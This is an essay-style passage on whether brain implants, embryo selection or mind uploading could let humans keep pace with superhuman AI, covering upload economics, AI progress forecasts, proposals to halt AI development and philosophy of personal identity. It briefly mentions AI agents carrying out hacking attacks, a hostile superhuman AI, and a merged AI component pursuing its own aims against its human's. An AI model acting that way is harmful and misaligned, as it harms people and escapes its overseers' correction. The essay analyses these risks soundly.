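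Speeding up or copying an uploaded mind adds more thought of the same kind. A million fast copies of a good mathematician would do a vast amount of mathematics, but they would all share the same blind spots. If Benson-Tilsen is right that nobody alive is clever enough to make AI safe, copying living people might not solve the problem, although centuries of concentrated thought could well take someone further than a single career does.

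Uploading removes several of the disadvantages humans have compared with AI, but it does not give them an advantage over it, because AI systems can also be fast, and their owners can copy and edit them.

### Hanson's upload economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, analysed how uploads would affect the labour market in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation). His central argument is that wages can stay high today partly because it takes about twenty years to produce another worker, and that this limit would disappear if anyone could copy a worker.

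Suppose an upload earns $30 an hour and costs $20 an hour to run. Whoever makes another copy gains $10 an hour, so people keep making copies, and the extra workers push wages down to about $20. If better hardware cuts the running cost to $2, wages fall to about $2. People with bodies can't live on that, so they drop out of the labour market.

Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, typically running about 1,000 times faster than a human brain. He expects the economy to double every month or so. Ordinary humans would live off their investments, which could grow very quickly, but anyone without assets would depend on charity. He doesn't think the uploads would be miserable, because although they would earn just enough to pay for their hardware, they would never need to feel hunger, and virtual luxuries would be cheap.

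Current hardware is far from these costs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, or about 4,500 to 9,000 AI chips with 288 gigabytes each. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, running the upload would cost roughly $13,000 to $27,000 an hour. The price would have to fall about a thousandfold before uploads could compete with ordinary workers.

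In the world Hanson describes, uploads are clearly useful because they do nearly all the work, but it is less clear whether they have control. Being needed would protect them as a group, though no single upload would have much bargaining power, because an employer could replace strikers with more copies of an upload who hadn't joined the strike.

### Uploads against designed AI

Hanson's scenario depends on uploads arriving before engineers design AI that can do the same work. In 2016 he thought designed AI would take much longer than uploads. Since then, AI systems have begun to do a good deal of paid intellectual work, and the best brain emulations are still of flies.

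Even if uploads did arrive first, designed AI might soon undercut them. The human brain evolved to fit inside a skull, run on very little energy, control a body and find a mate. An emulation has to reproduce all of that machinery, because its makers don't know which parts they could safely remove. AI designed for a task such as accounting can leave out functions the task doesn't need, such as jealousy and the sense of smell.

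Hanson's argument also applies to uploads. If an AI can do an upload's job for $1 an hour, the wage falls to about $1, and an upload that costs $2 an hour to run can no longer pay for its hardware. Uploads would be in the same position as the biological humans they had replaced, except that an upload that couldn't pay its bills could be switched off.

Most ways around this don't require uploading. Uploads could live on income from property, or governments could reserve certain jobs for them, but both would work just as well for people with bodies. An upload could also cut its costs by deleting the parts of its mind it didn't need for work. With enough deletions, though, it would start to resemble the designed AI it was competing with, and employing it might no longer count as employing a human.

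### Brain-inspired AI and human motives

Bostrom worried in *Superintelligence* that emulation research might never reach uploads, because partial knowledge of the brain would let engineers build brain-inspired AI first. Someone who worked out how the cortex learns could use that method in a machine without scanning anybody's brain. The machine might be highly capable but lack human concerns, and its builders might not understand it well. In the 2008 roadmap, he and Sandberg had listed better AI among the benefits of partial results.

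Brain maps are already being used in AI research on a small scale. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the design for an artificial network that learns to control a virtual body. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that Carlos Ribeiro, who worked on the map, suggested the fly's nervous system could offer principles for more efficient artificial systems. But connectomes have contributed little to recent progress in AI, so Bostrom's worry is probably less pressing than it was in 2014. If dangerous AI is going to arrive before uploads anyway, emulation research can do little to change which comes first.

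Uploads would have human motives, which Bostrom counted as a reason to want them to come first. Altman's hope for a single team of humans and AI depends on its members caring about each other. A faithful upload of a kind person would be kind from the start, without anyone having to define kindness or train a machine to show it.

Human motives also include greed and cruelty, and an upload driven by either could do a lot of harm if it ran 1,000 times faster than everyone else. Much would depend on who chose the people to copy. Employers in Hanson's economy would pick those who worked hardest, and a dictator would pick the most loyal. An owner who could edit uploads might also remove the human motives that made them worth creating.

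Low-fidelity uploads are another danger. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked whether an imperfect human upload would lose its abilities or its values first. Losing abilities first would produce a failed upload that did little damage, but losing values first would produce a capable mind that only seemed to be the person who was scanned. The commenter suggested testing this on animals. An uploaded mouse might show whether temperament survives uploading, but not whether human values do, such as a person's commitment to keeping promises.

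## Time, access and pressure to adopt

Enhancement can save people from replacement only if it works before superhuman AI settles who does the work and who is in charge, and only if it reaches enough people.

### How long each route would take

Neuralink's implant is the furthest along. The FDA allowed the first tests in people in May 2023, and Arbaugh received his implant in January 2024, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that it had FDA permission for its first pivotal trial, the stage that produces evidence for an application to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that just over 30 people have taken part in the company's work. The new trial will recruit people with ALS, a disease that destroys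 the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last, and Antena 3's *Neuralink a primit aprobare în SUA pentru un implant* (2026) notes that success would not automatically let the company sell the implant.

Getting from the first permission to the pivotal trial has therefore taken three and a half years for a device meant for patients with severe paralysis. A version for healthy people would need separate evidence that its benefits outweigh the risks of brain surgery. Musk predicted in 2018 that symbiosis would take about a decade, which leaves about two years.

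Merge Labs expects many years of research. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* describes the company as pre-prototype, and Merge Labs says it has to increase the bandwidth and brain coverage of existing devices "by several orders of magnitude".

A child selected as an embryo today needs about two decades to reach working age, and longer to become a researcher. Better laboratory methods can't shorten childhood. Iterated selection would add the time it takes to make usable human eggs from stem cells. Uploading has no credible date, since even the optimistic plan for mapping a mouse brain takes about five years, and a map is only part of an upload.

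### How fast AI is moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by estimating the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. It determines length by timing people on the tasks, which are mostly in software. It published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a working year around the middle of 2028.

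These measurements are rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell where its limit was. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic, because a program can score them all and few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative.

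METR's new task set includes more open-ended work, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this weakness lasts, people will keep a useful role in setting goals and judging results, and they will have more time to enhance themselves.

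In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmarks with records of how staff at AI companies use AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, models handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusts the company's figure, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Exponential growth could close such a gap quickly, as Naam acknowledges, so the doubling time matters more than the starting point. Going from 16 minutes to a working week requires a little over seven doublings, which would take about two years at 3.6 months each and more than seven years at a year each. Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, but five months is a short period for judging a trend.

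Evidence from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points the other way. METR spent 11 weeks there studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

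Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that more computing power for training was not the cause.

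Forecasters reacted strongly to the assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on by itself than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress in the group, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 a little below 50%.

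A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, but it could presumably help build a system that did. Some people expect a much longer wait. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong forum discussion, called others there "crazy overconfident" that humanity knows enough to build AGI this decade.

### A fast forecast and a slow one

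The table compares what each route might have achieved if superhuman AI arrived in 2028 or in 2050. Both dates are illustrative.

| Route | By 2028 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's implant | More patients, perhaps early sales for paralysis | Possibly in use by healthy people |
| Merge Labs' device | Early trials at best | Possibly in use |
| Embryo selection | Oldest children about seven | Oldest nearly 30 |
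| Iterated selection | No children | Adults only if births begin by the early 2030s |
| Uploading | None | Unknown |

If the fast forecast is right, no route would be ready in time. Nothing that exists in 2026 could become a working merger for large numbers of healthy people within two years, even if every trial went well.

On the slow forecast, engineers would have more time to build better implants, but that would not remove the limits on how fast people think and choose. Embryo selection would have produced working adults by 2050, but with claimed average gains of only about 7 IQ points. Iterated selection could offer much more, but if the first such children were born in 2036, they would be only 14 in 2050.

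The 2050 column is also based on the assumption that matching AI on the day it becomes superhuman is enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think trying to keep pace with AI through enhancement is hopeless. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the book's website, they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T Ford. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before the car, or even soon after it.

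### Catching up afterwards

AI could shorten some of these timetables. AI software already decodes brain signals and traces neurons in brain scans, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI aimed narrowly at biotechnology might speed up work on enhancing human intelligence. They also see a risk that partial knowledge of how brains store thoughts would give AI researchers ideas before biologists could finish using it. Bostrom has a similar worry about brain emulation.

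Some steps are harder to speed up. Finding out whether an implant is still safe after ten years takes ten years, unless simulations become good enough to replace the wait.

A more ambitious plan is to build superhuman AI first and let it work out how to enhance people. Until it did, unenhanced humans would have to live alongside it. If the AI were hostile, they would probably never get the chance to catch up. If it cared about people or reliably obeyed them, they would already have the safety that merger was supposed to provide, though they might still want enhancement for other reasons, perhaps to understand what the machines were doing, as Blania hopes.

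If the AI obeyed only a government or a company, those in charge would decide who got enhanced and on what terms. Enhancement could then restore other people's abilities but not their control.

### Halting AI to buy time

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to stop AI development first and enhance people during the halt. They set out the reasoning in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on the book's website:

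1. Making superhuman AI safe is probably possible, but people are nowhere near a solution and can't reliably tell whether a proposed one would work.
2. AI can't solve the problem for them, because a system clever enough to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.
3. People somewhat more capable than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might solve it, because they might learn to notice and correct their own mistakes.
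4. Such people would have ordinary human motives, so they would be easier to trust than AI.
5. Even they would need years or decades without a race, so AI companies have to stop first.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan could not run alongside AI development and call its prospects "very uncertain". They recommend pursuing other approaches too.

The length of the halt is an obvious difficulty. If iterated selection took ten years to develop and the children started research at 25, they would begin about 35 years into the halt, with the problem still to solve. A method that worked on adults would be much quicker, but nobody has one with large effects. Throughout the halt, every country capable of building advanced AI would have to keep to the agreement, even as computers got cheaper. *HIA and X-risk part 1* supports the idea but describes the initial delay as unstable.

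The third step is also doubtful. Einstein is an odd example of someone who knows when he is wrong, since he spent his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that never succeeded. Greater intelligence might help people either notice their errors or defend them more cleverly.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen supports enhancement with a reversal test, which asks whether the opposite change would help. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger and that the present level is unlikely to be ideal, so making them more intelligent would probably help. One objection to the first claim is that intelligent people also build dangerous AI, so lower intelligence might reduce the danger. A halt to AI development weakens this objection, as long as enhanced people don't join secret AI projects.

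Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might reasonably fear a power grab by a team of enhanced researchers. They propose enhancing people slowly, choosing visibly altruistic candidates and putting them in a well-designed institution. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought people working now were the most likely to make AI safe, but added that it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no plan for using it.

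The slowdown proposals of 2026 have a different purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown after AI agents carried out several hacking attacks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and US President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security have improved greatly, according to thezvi. Such a pause could end long before any enhanced child grew up. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome allies who reject enhancement, because they think the halt is necessary either way.

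### Who would get enhanced

Surgery limits how many people could have an implant. Suppose a surgical robot could fit four implants a day, 250 days a year. Giving implants to 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, within ten years would take 80,000 robots, each with an operating theatre and staff. If one operation in a thousand caused serious harm, 800,000 people would be harmed. Avoiding surgery on this scale is a strong argument for Merge Labs' approach, if it works.

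Even volunteers may not qualify. In May 2024, Investor.bg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed up for Neuralink's first trial but fewer than 100 were eligible, and that most of the volunteers were white men. Early trials have to be selective, so these figures are weak evidence about eventual access, but the first people to benefit are unlikely to be representative of humanity.

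The cost of a brain implant includes upkeep as well as surgery. Lrytas' *Elono Musko kompanija gavo teisę atlikti pirmuosius smegenų implantų bandymus su žmonėmis* (2023), which draws on BBC reporting, raises questions about who could afford maintenance and what would happen to a user's body if the device suddenly failed. It also quotes Nita Farahany, an expert on the ethics and law of new technology, who expects people to gain a new kind of self-determination but lose freedom of thought and mental privacy.

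Owning an implant may give someone little control over it if a company controls the software. Arbaugh's implant regained performance after some of its threads came loose because Neuralink rewrote the decoder. A company that can repair an implant remotely could probably also change its terms, raise the price of updates or go bankrupt. A paralysed patient may find this risk worth taking. Someone who wants a brain–computer interface to keep control over AI has reason to hesitate, because Musk, who founded Neuralink, and Altman, who co-founded Merge Labs, also run AI companies.

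Unequal access matters less for some aims than for others. A small group of enhanced researchers could make AI safe for everyone. But if only ten million people could work as well as AI, the rest of humanity would still be out of work, and would depend on the generosity of the enhanced or on laws the enhanced chose to keep. One of Musk's reasons for symbiosis in 2018 was to stop governments and corporations from monopolising intelligence, but implants for a rich minority would create a smaller version of that monopoly.

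The price of enhancement might fall, as it did for mobile phones. A fifteen-year delay did little lasting harm to people who couldn't afford the first phones. A similar delay in getting enhancement could do much more harm if early buyers gained a large advantage in earning money and holding office, because they could use that advantage to stay ahead.

### How free is the choice?

People could refuse enhancement, but refusing would put them at a greater disadvantage as more people accepted it. Suppose an implant's user loses 3 points in money, risk and privacy. The user also gains 5 points over anyone without an implant, and that person loses 5. The table shows how one person fares.

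| | Others refuse | Others adopt |
|---|---|---|
| This person refuses | 0 | −5 |
| This person adopts | +2 | −3 |

Each person does better by adopting, whatever the others do, so everyone adopts. The advantages then cancel out, and everyone ends up at −3 instead of 0. Each person chose freely in the sense that nobody forced them, but they would all have preferred a world without the implant.

The result changes if the implant also has a benefit that doesn't depend on who else has one. If that benefit were worth 4 points, everyone would end up at +1. Better health or memory might be such a benefit, and so might keeping people in work alongside AI, if the implant really did that. An implant that mainly helps one applicant get a job ahead of another would not change the result.

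Embryo selection puts the pressure to adopt it on parents, and the child has no say. If parents came to think a child conceived naturally would be at a disadvantage, each birth would involve IVF and its costs. Some would probably have fewer children, which is the opposite of what pronatalists want.

Governments could protect people who refuse enhancement by keeping jobs and public services open to them, as Ball expects. But governments also compete with each other, and a country whose rival had enhanced its soldiers and scientists would face the choice in the table. If it refused, there would be no higher authority to protect it.

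### What competition may remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked where such competition might lead over the long term. Evolution favours whatever traits spread, and he saw no guarantee that these would continue to be traits people value. Humour, art, friendship and play survived partly because they helped human ancestors attract mates and allies. In a world of enhanced people and uploads, they might become a waste of time.

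Bostrom described two ways competition between minds could go wrong. In one, minds give up everything they enjoy and only work, because those that keep their hobbies fall behind. In the other, they hand over one mental function after another to specialised programs that do it better. Each step gives them an advantage, but the result could be a highly productive economy in which nobody is conscious.

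This process is faster when the economy grows faster. Suppose one group reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a tenth of its income on things it enjoys and grows by 9%. If the first group starts with 1% of all wealth, it takes about 500 years to reach half. In an economy like Hanson's, which doubles every month or so, a group with the same habits would get there in about seven and a half years.

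A merged person could face a similar choice every day. Someone who checks each suggestion from their AI half before acting on it will be slower than someone who accepts them all. If employers reward speed, they will favour the people who use their own judgement least.

Bostrom's argument doesn't show that this has to happen. People with secure property could get by without keeping up if they didn't mind owning a shrinking share, and customers might go on paying for human company. If competition did threaten everything people value, he thought the only remedy might be worldwide coordination to make the traits they value profitable, for example by taxing minds that lack them and subsidising those that keep them. That coordination would have to begin while people who cared about those traits still had the power to set it up.

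## Whether the person survives

People who hand over their mental functions to machines one at a time may stop existing at some point in the process. If they do, merging with AI is another form of human replacement, and the people who chose it would not be there to benefit, however capable their successors were.

Genetic enhancement avoids this problem because no existing adult goes through it. Replacing brain tissue and uploading both raise three questions:

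1. Is the result conscious? A conscious being has experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain.
2. Is the result the same person as the one who went in?
3. Does the result contain what matters in survival, meaning whatever gives people a reason to care about their own future?

The answers can differ. An exact duplicate of a living person could be fully conscious and still be someone else.

"Same person" also has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes what sort of person someone is from whether that individual still exists. Friends might say that a man has been a different person since his stroke, but he is still the individual who had it. Philosophers call being one and the same individual, however much that individual has changed, "numerical identity."

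### Three accounts and four cases

On the psychological account, people persist through psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at one time to a person at another. The chains have to overlap because requiring direct memory gives impossible results. In the encyclopedia's example, a student pays a library fine, a middle-aged lawyer remembers paying it, and an old woman remembers being the lawyer but has forgotten her youth. If direct memory were the test, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the student would not be the old woman. Overlapping chains make all three the same person. The earlier mental states must also cause the later ones, and philosophers disagree about whether copying is the right sort of cause.

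On the organism account, known as animalism, a person is a human animal and usually lasts as long as the animal stays alive. This fits the ordinary belief that everyone was once a foetus, which had no memories or intentions to pass on. The account is harder to accept for brain transplants, because most animalists would say that a man whose brain was moved into another body stayed behind without it. They accept this because they think denying that people are animals is worse. A human animal has a working brain and presumably thinks, so if people are not animals, there seem to be two thinkers wherever there is one person.

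On the brain account, a person goes wherever their living brain goes, which is the natural answer about transplants. The British philosopher Derek Parfit combined this with the psychological account by requiring psychological continuity with its normal cause, which is enough of the same brain. He later argued that each person is the part of a human animal that does the thinking. Olson (2015), a leading defender of animalism, replies that this later view conflicts with every psychological account, including Parfit's own.

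The table applies each account to four cases.

| Case | Psychological continuity | Living organism | Continuing brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor implant | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Neuron-by-neuron replacement | Survives if the new parts support a mind | May survive while the body lives | Depends on whether a brain must be living tissue |
| Scan that destroys the brain | Survives only if copying is the right sort of cause | Dies | Dies |
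| Scan that leaves the original alive | Disputed, because two beings continue one psychology | Original survives, and the upload is someone else | Original survives, and the upload is someone else |

A motor implant such as Arbaugh's reads signals from neurons without taking over their work, so it gives patients in today's trials no reason to doubt that they remain the same people. Under animalism, even replacing the whole brain neuron by neuron might threaten the animal no more than an artificial heart would, if the artificial brain kept the heart and lungs going. But if engineers then moved the processing to a computer and discarded the body, the animal would die.

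Philosophers are divided on personal identity. David Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological account and 17% a biological one. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate out of new matter, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

### Would an upload be conscious?

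Functionalists hold that anything with the right organisation has a mind, whatever it is made of, while biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He concedes that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

To support his view, he imagines a tiny device that learns how one neuron responds to its inputs and then takes its place. More devices do the same for the other neurons until none are left. If every replacement is perfect, the person behaves exactly as before and reports that everything feels normal. There are three things that could happen to the person's consciousness:

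1. It vanishes suddenly. Replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would then end a full mental life, which seems very unlikely.
2. It fades. Someone halfway through might see only in black and white and still sincerely insist that the world was as colourful as ever. Their mind would be working normally, yet they would be badly wrong about their own experience.
3. It stays. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible, and concludes that a complete upload would be conscious too.

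A doubter should probably argue that experience fades as neurons are replaced. If the replacements work perfectly, the person will report nothing wrong whether or not anything is wrong, so the reports aren't evidence. Chalmers argues instead that it would be strange for a person to be so mistaken about their own experience. People do make smaller mistakes of this kind. Many think their whole field of vision is sharp, for example, when only the centre is. Failing to notice the loss of all colour would be a far bigger mistake, but biological theorists can say that this is what happens when parts that merely imitate neurons take over.

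The argument also depends on the replacements copying everything relevant, which current fly models don't come close to doing. The relevant parts may not all be in the brain. O'Connor (2026) mentions the view that consciousness arises from interaction between brain and body. Chalmers allows for this by giving his upload a physical or virtual body, but whether a virtual body would be enough is also disputed. He notes that a simulated computer really is a computer, but a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. He thinks simulating consciousness would produce real consciousness, while biological theorists think it would not.

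### One per cent a month

A conscious upload could still be someone new. Chalmers's argument that it would be the same person uses a man called Dave. Each month for 100 months, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do the same job. If Dave₀ is the original and Daveₙ is the result after *n* months, the argument runs:

1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
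2. If every one of those steps preserves the person, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.
3. Therefore Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if a is b and b is c, then a is c. The first premise is plausible because it's hard to see how a 1% change could kill anyone. If 1% seems too much, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time. Anyone who still rejects the premise has to say that replacing a single neuron can end a life.

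The usual reply compares Dave to a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to destroy the heap, but removing all of them does. Similarly, Dave might not survive a series of steps that each look harmless. Survival might come in degrees, so that each month's Dave is mostly but not entirely a continuation of the last. Or there might be a period in the middle when there is no fact about whether he still exists.

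Chalmers answers that if gradual replacement kills people, so might ordinary life, since everyone's brain exchanges its matter over the years. But ordinary turnover puts new molecules into living cells, while the surgeons swap living cells for chips. If a farmer replaces a wooden fence with steel, one post at a time, he ends up with no wooden fence, and whether the original fence still exists depends on whether it had to be made of wood. Dave's survival likewise depends on whether he had to be made of living tissue, however slowly the surgeons replace it.

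Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. It is hard to see why doing it all at once would be different, and an instant replacement looks very much like a destructive scan. Wiley and Koene make a similar argument, starting at 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days for a whole brain, and then increasing the rate.

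Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, tries to block this. He argues that people might survive gradual replacement but not a scan, because the speed of replacement affects whether ordinary objects persist. A car that gets a few new parts at each service is still the same car. If the mechanics threw away every part overnight and built the same model from new ones, it would be a different car. Weber explains this by arguing that a lasting object causes its own later states. During gradual replacement, most of the object is still there at each step to cause the next state, but when everything is replaced at once, hardly any of it is.

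Weber's distinction gives people a reason to prefer gradual replacement, which Chalmers also considers the safest kind of uploading. But each chip gets its settings by copying a neuron, so gradual replacement could be described as 86 billion small scans. A person might also differ from a car. Chalmers suspects that it is partly a matter of words whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship, but whether someone is about to die seems to be a deeper question.

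### When the original is still there

Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* shows why scanning a mind is troubling. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract from a 2019 book by the philosopher Susan Schneider, retells the story. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner expecting to wake up healthy, but when the doctor tells him he can come out, he realises he is still the one with the tumour. The android gets his legal identity and possessions, and Jake lives out his days in a colony on the moon.

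A copy like this would not help keep Jake relevant. If a worker had herself scanned because AI was about to take her job, her upload might stay employed. But she would still have the same brain and the same prospects, and she would also have to compete with an upload that knew everything she knew.

Harmless scans also give a reason to doubt that a person survives a destructive one. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact, and he calls the being with the original brain BioDave and the upload DigiDave. BioDave would naturally keep Dave's house and friends, which suggests that he is Dave and DigiDave is not. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it's hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

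BioDave and DigiDave can't both be Dave in the strict sense. If they were, they would be the same person as each other, but within minutes they have different thoughts in different places, and one could die while the other lived.

Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. On this view, DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. This is logically consistent, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happens to someone else. Another solution is to require psychological continuity with exactly one future being. The encyclopedia shows how odd this is with a case in which surgeons move the two halves of a brain into two empty heads. The patient would survive if the surgeons destroyed one half but die if they saved both. If copying to a computer also counts as psychological continuity, a scan that harmed no cells would still kill the person scanned.

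Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could work only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel. A person could then have many instances, as a novel has many copies. Burning one copy doesn't destroy the novel, but this is little comfort to someone who thinks of themselves as one of the copies.

### Parfit's answer

Parfit thought people worry about the wrong thing when they ask whether they would survive. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (1987), he imagines operations that replace different shares of a person's cells with exact duplicates. The patient clearly survives if 1% are replaced, but the result seems to be only a replica if all of them are. Most people therefore believe there must be a point in between, perhaps at 49%, where replacing a few more cells would mean the patient dies instead of surviving. Nobody could find that point, because the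 person who woke up would have the same memories and feel the same on either side of it.

Parfit concludes that there is no such point. He compares the question to one about a club that people revive years later with the same name and rules: have they restarted the old club or founded a new one just like it? Someone who knows everything that happened has nothing left to find out about which it is. In his view, a person is likewise a series of thoughts and experiences linked by causes, with no separate self behind them. In the middle of the range, "he survived" and "a replica took his place" therefore describe the same events.

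Parfit then considers dividing a brain between two bodies. Neither resulting person would be the original, so the original would cease to exist. But each would have the original's memories, character and plans. He thinks this would be about as good as ordinary survival. He concludes that people have reason to want someone in the future to continue their psychology, and that it doesn't matter whether that person is identical to them.

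If Parfit is right, a faithful destructive scan might give people everything that matters, even if the upload isn't strictly the same person. But his view is hard to accept from BioDave's position. Suppose an hour after the scan, the company offers to kill BioDave painlessly, since DigiDave is running well. If only psychological continuity matters, BioDave should mind losing the past hour but not much else. Few people in his place would agree. Parfit would say their fear comes from a false belief in a deeper self, though he admitted that his own view is hard to believe.

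Parfit's view also weakens the case for uploading. If continuing to exist doesn't matter in itself, people have less reason to go to great lengths to do it. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond human limits, therefore face a choice. They can follow Parfit, and have to explain why people should want to survive as posthumans, or keep the ordinary view that survival is what matters, and have to explain how a person could survive as a posthuman. They could instead defend merger on the grounds that its results would be good, but then they would no longer be promising to save the people alive today.

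### Could merger amount to suicide?

Futurism reports that Schneider wrote in the Financial Times that Musk's plan to merge with AI could amount to "suicide for the human mind."

First, merging with AI might end consciousness. If chips can't support consciousness, someone who replaced the conscious parts of their brain with them would become what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Functionalists reply that chips with the right organisation would support consciousness, for the reasons Chalmers gives. Nautilus has quoted Schneider as saying that an upload "wouldn't be conscious", which is much harder to defend than her claim that it might not be. But even a modest probability matters. If a procedure had a 10% chance of turning people into zombies, and a billion people had it, the expected loss would be 100 million people, and nobody would notice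 anything wrong.

This danger depends on whether a device takes over from the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness. A person who adds a chip and leaves those parts alone runs little risk of becoming a zombie.

Schneider's second reason is that a person might change too much. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who gets a chip for working memory, then another for a link to the internet, and goes on adding enhancements for years. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?" She could be asking when the person becomes a very different sort of person or when they stop existing. Children grow into adults with hardly any of the same beliefs or interests, and nobody thinks they stop existing when they grow up.

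Chalmers replies similarly. He thinks the original person survives if engineers overhaul a mind one part at a time and each stage is reasonably continuous with the last. But gradual changes can add up until the person has almost nothing in common with their original self. Suppose each yearly upgrade preserves 90% of the remaining direct links, such as memories and lasting aims, between a person and their original self. About 35% would be left after ten years, and about 0.5% after fifty. On the psychological account this is still the same person, but someone who cares about their present loves and projects might see little reason to look forward to that future.

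In Nautilus, Schneider also argues that having the same mental pattern isn't enough for survival, because the android has Jake's pattern and isn't Jake. She proposes that a person might also need to follow a continuous path through space and time, which would rule out survival by scanning. Neuron-by-neuron replacement inside the skull could still meet this requirement, so her proposal counts against uploading by scan more than against merger in general.

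### A brain that is one part in a thousand

There may also be a problem when the brain loses nothing. Suppose a woman connects her healthy brain to an AI part with the same capacity, so that each supplies half of the total. Engineers then keep upgrading the AI part. When it has ten times the capacity of her brain, her brain supplies about 9% of the total. When it has a thousand times the capacity, her brain supplies about 0.1%.

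She survives according to all three accounts of identity. Her body is alive, her brain is intact, and her memories and character continue. But most of the combined mind's activity now happens outside her brain. An owner looking to save money might notice that removing the brain would reduce the combined mind's capacity by only 0.1%.

Even with a small share of the capacity, the woman's brain could direct the AI part, as the limbic system directs the cortex in Musk's picture, if the AI part had no aims of its own and only worked out how to achieve hers. But if the AI part had its own aims and the combined system weighed aims in proportion to capacity, hers would get 1/1,001 of the weight.

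What happens when the two parts disagree shows whose goals direct the whole. If her brain's goal is to give money away and the AI part's goal is to invest it, someone could see where the money goes. She would also need to be able to correct or disconnect the AI part.

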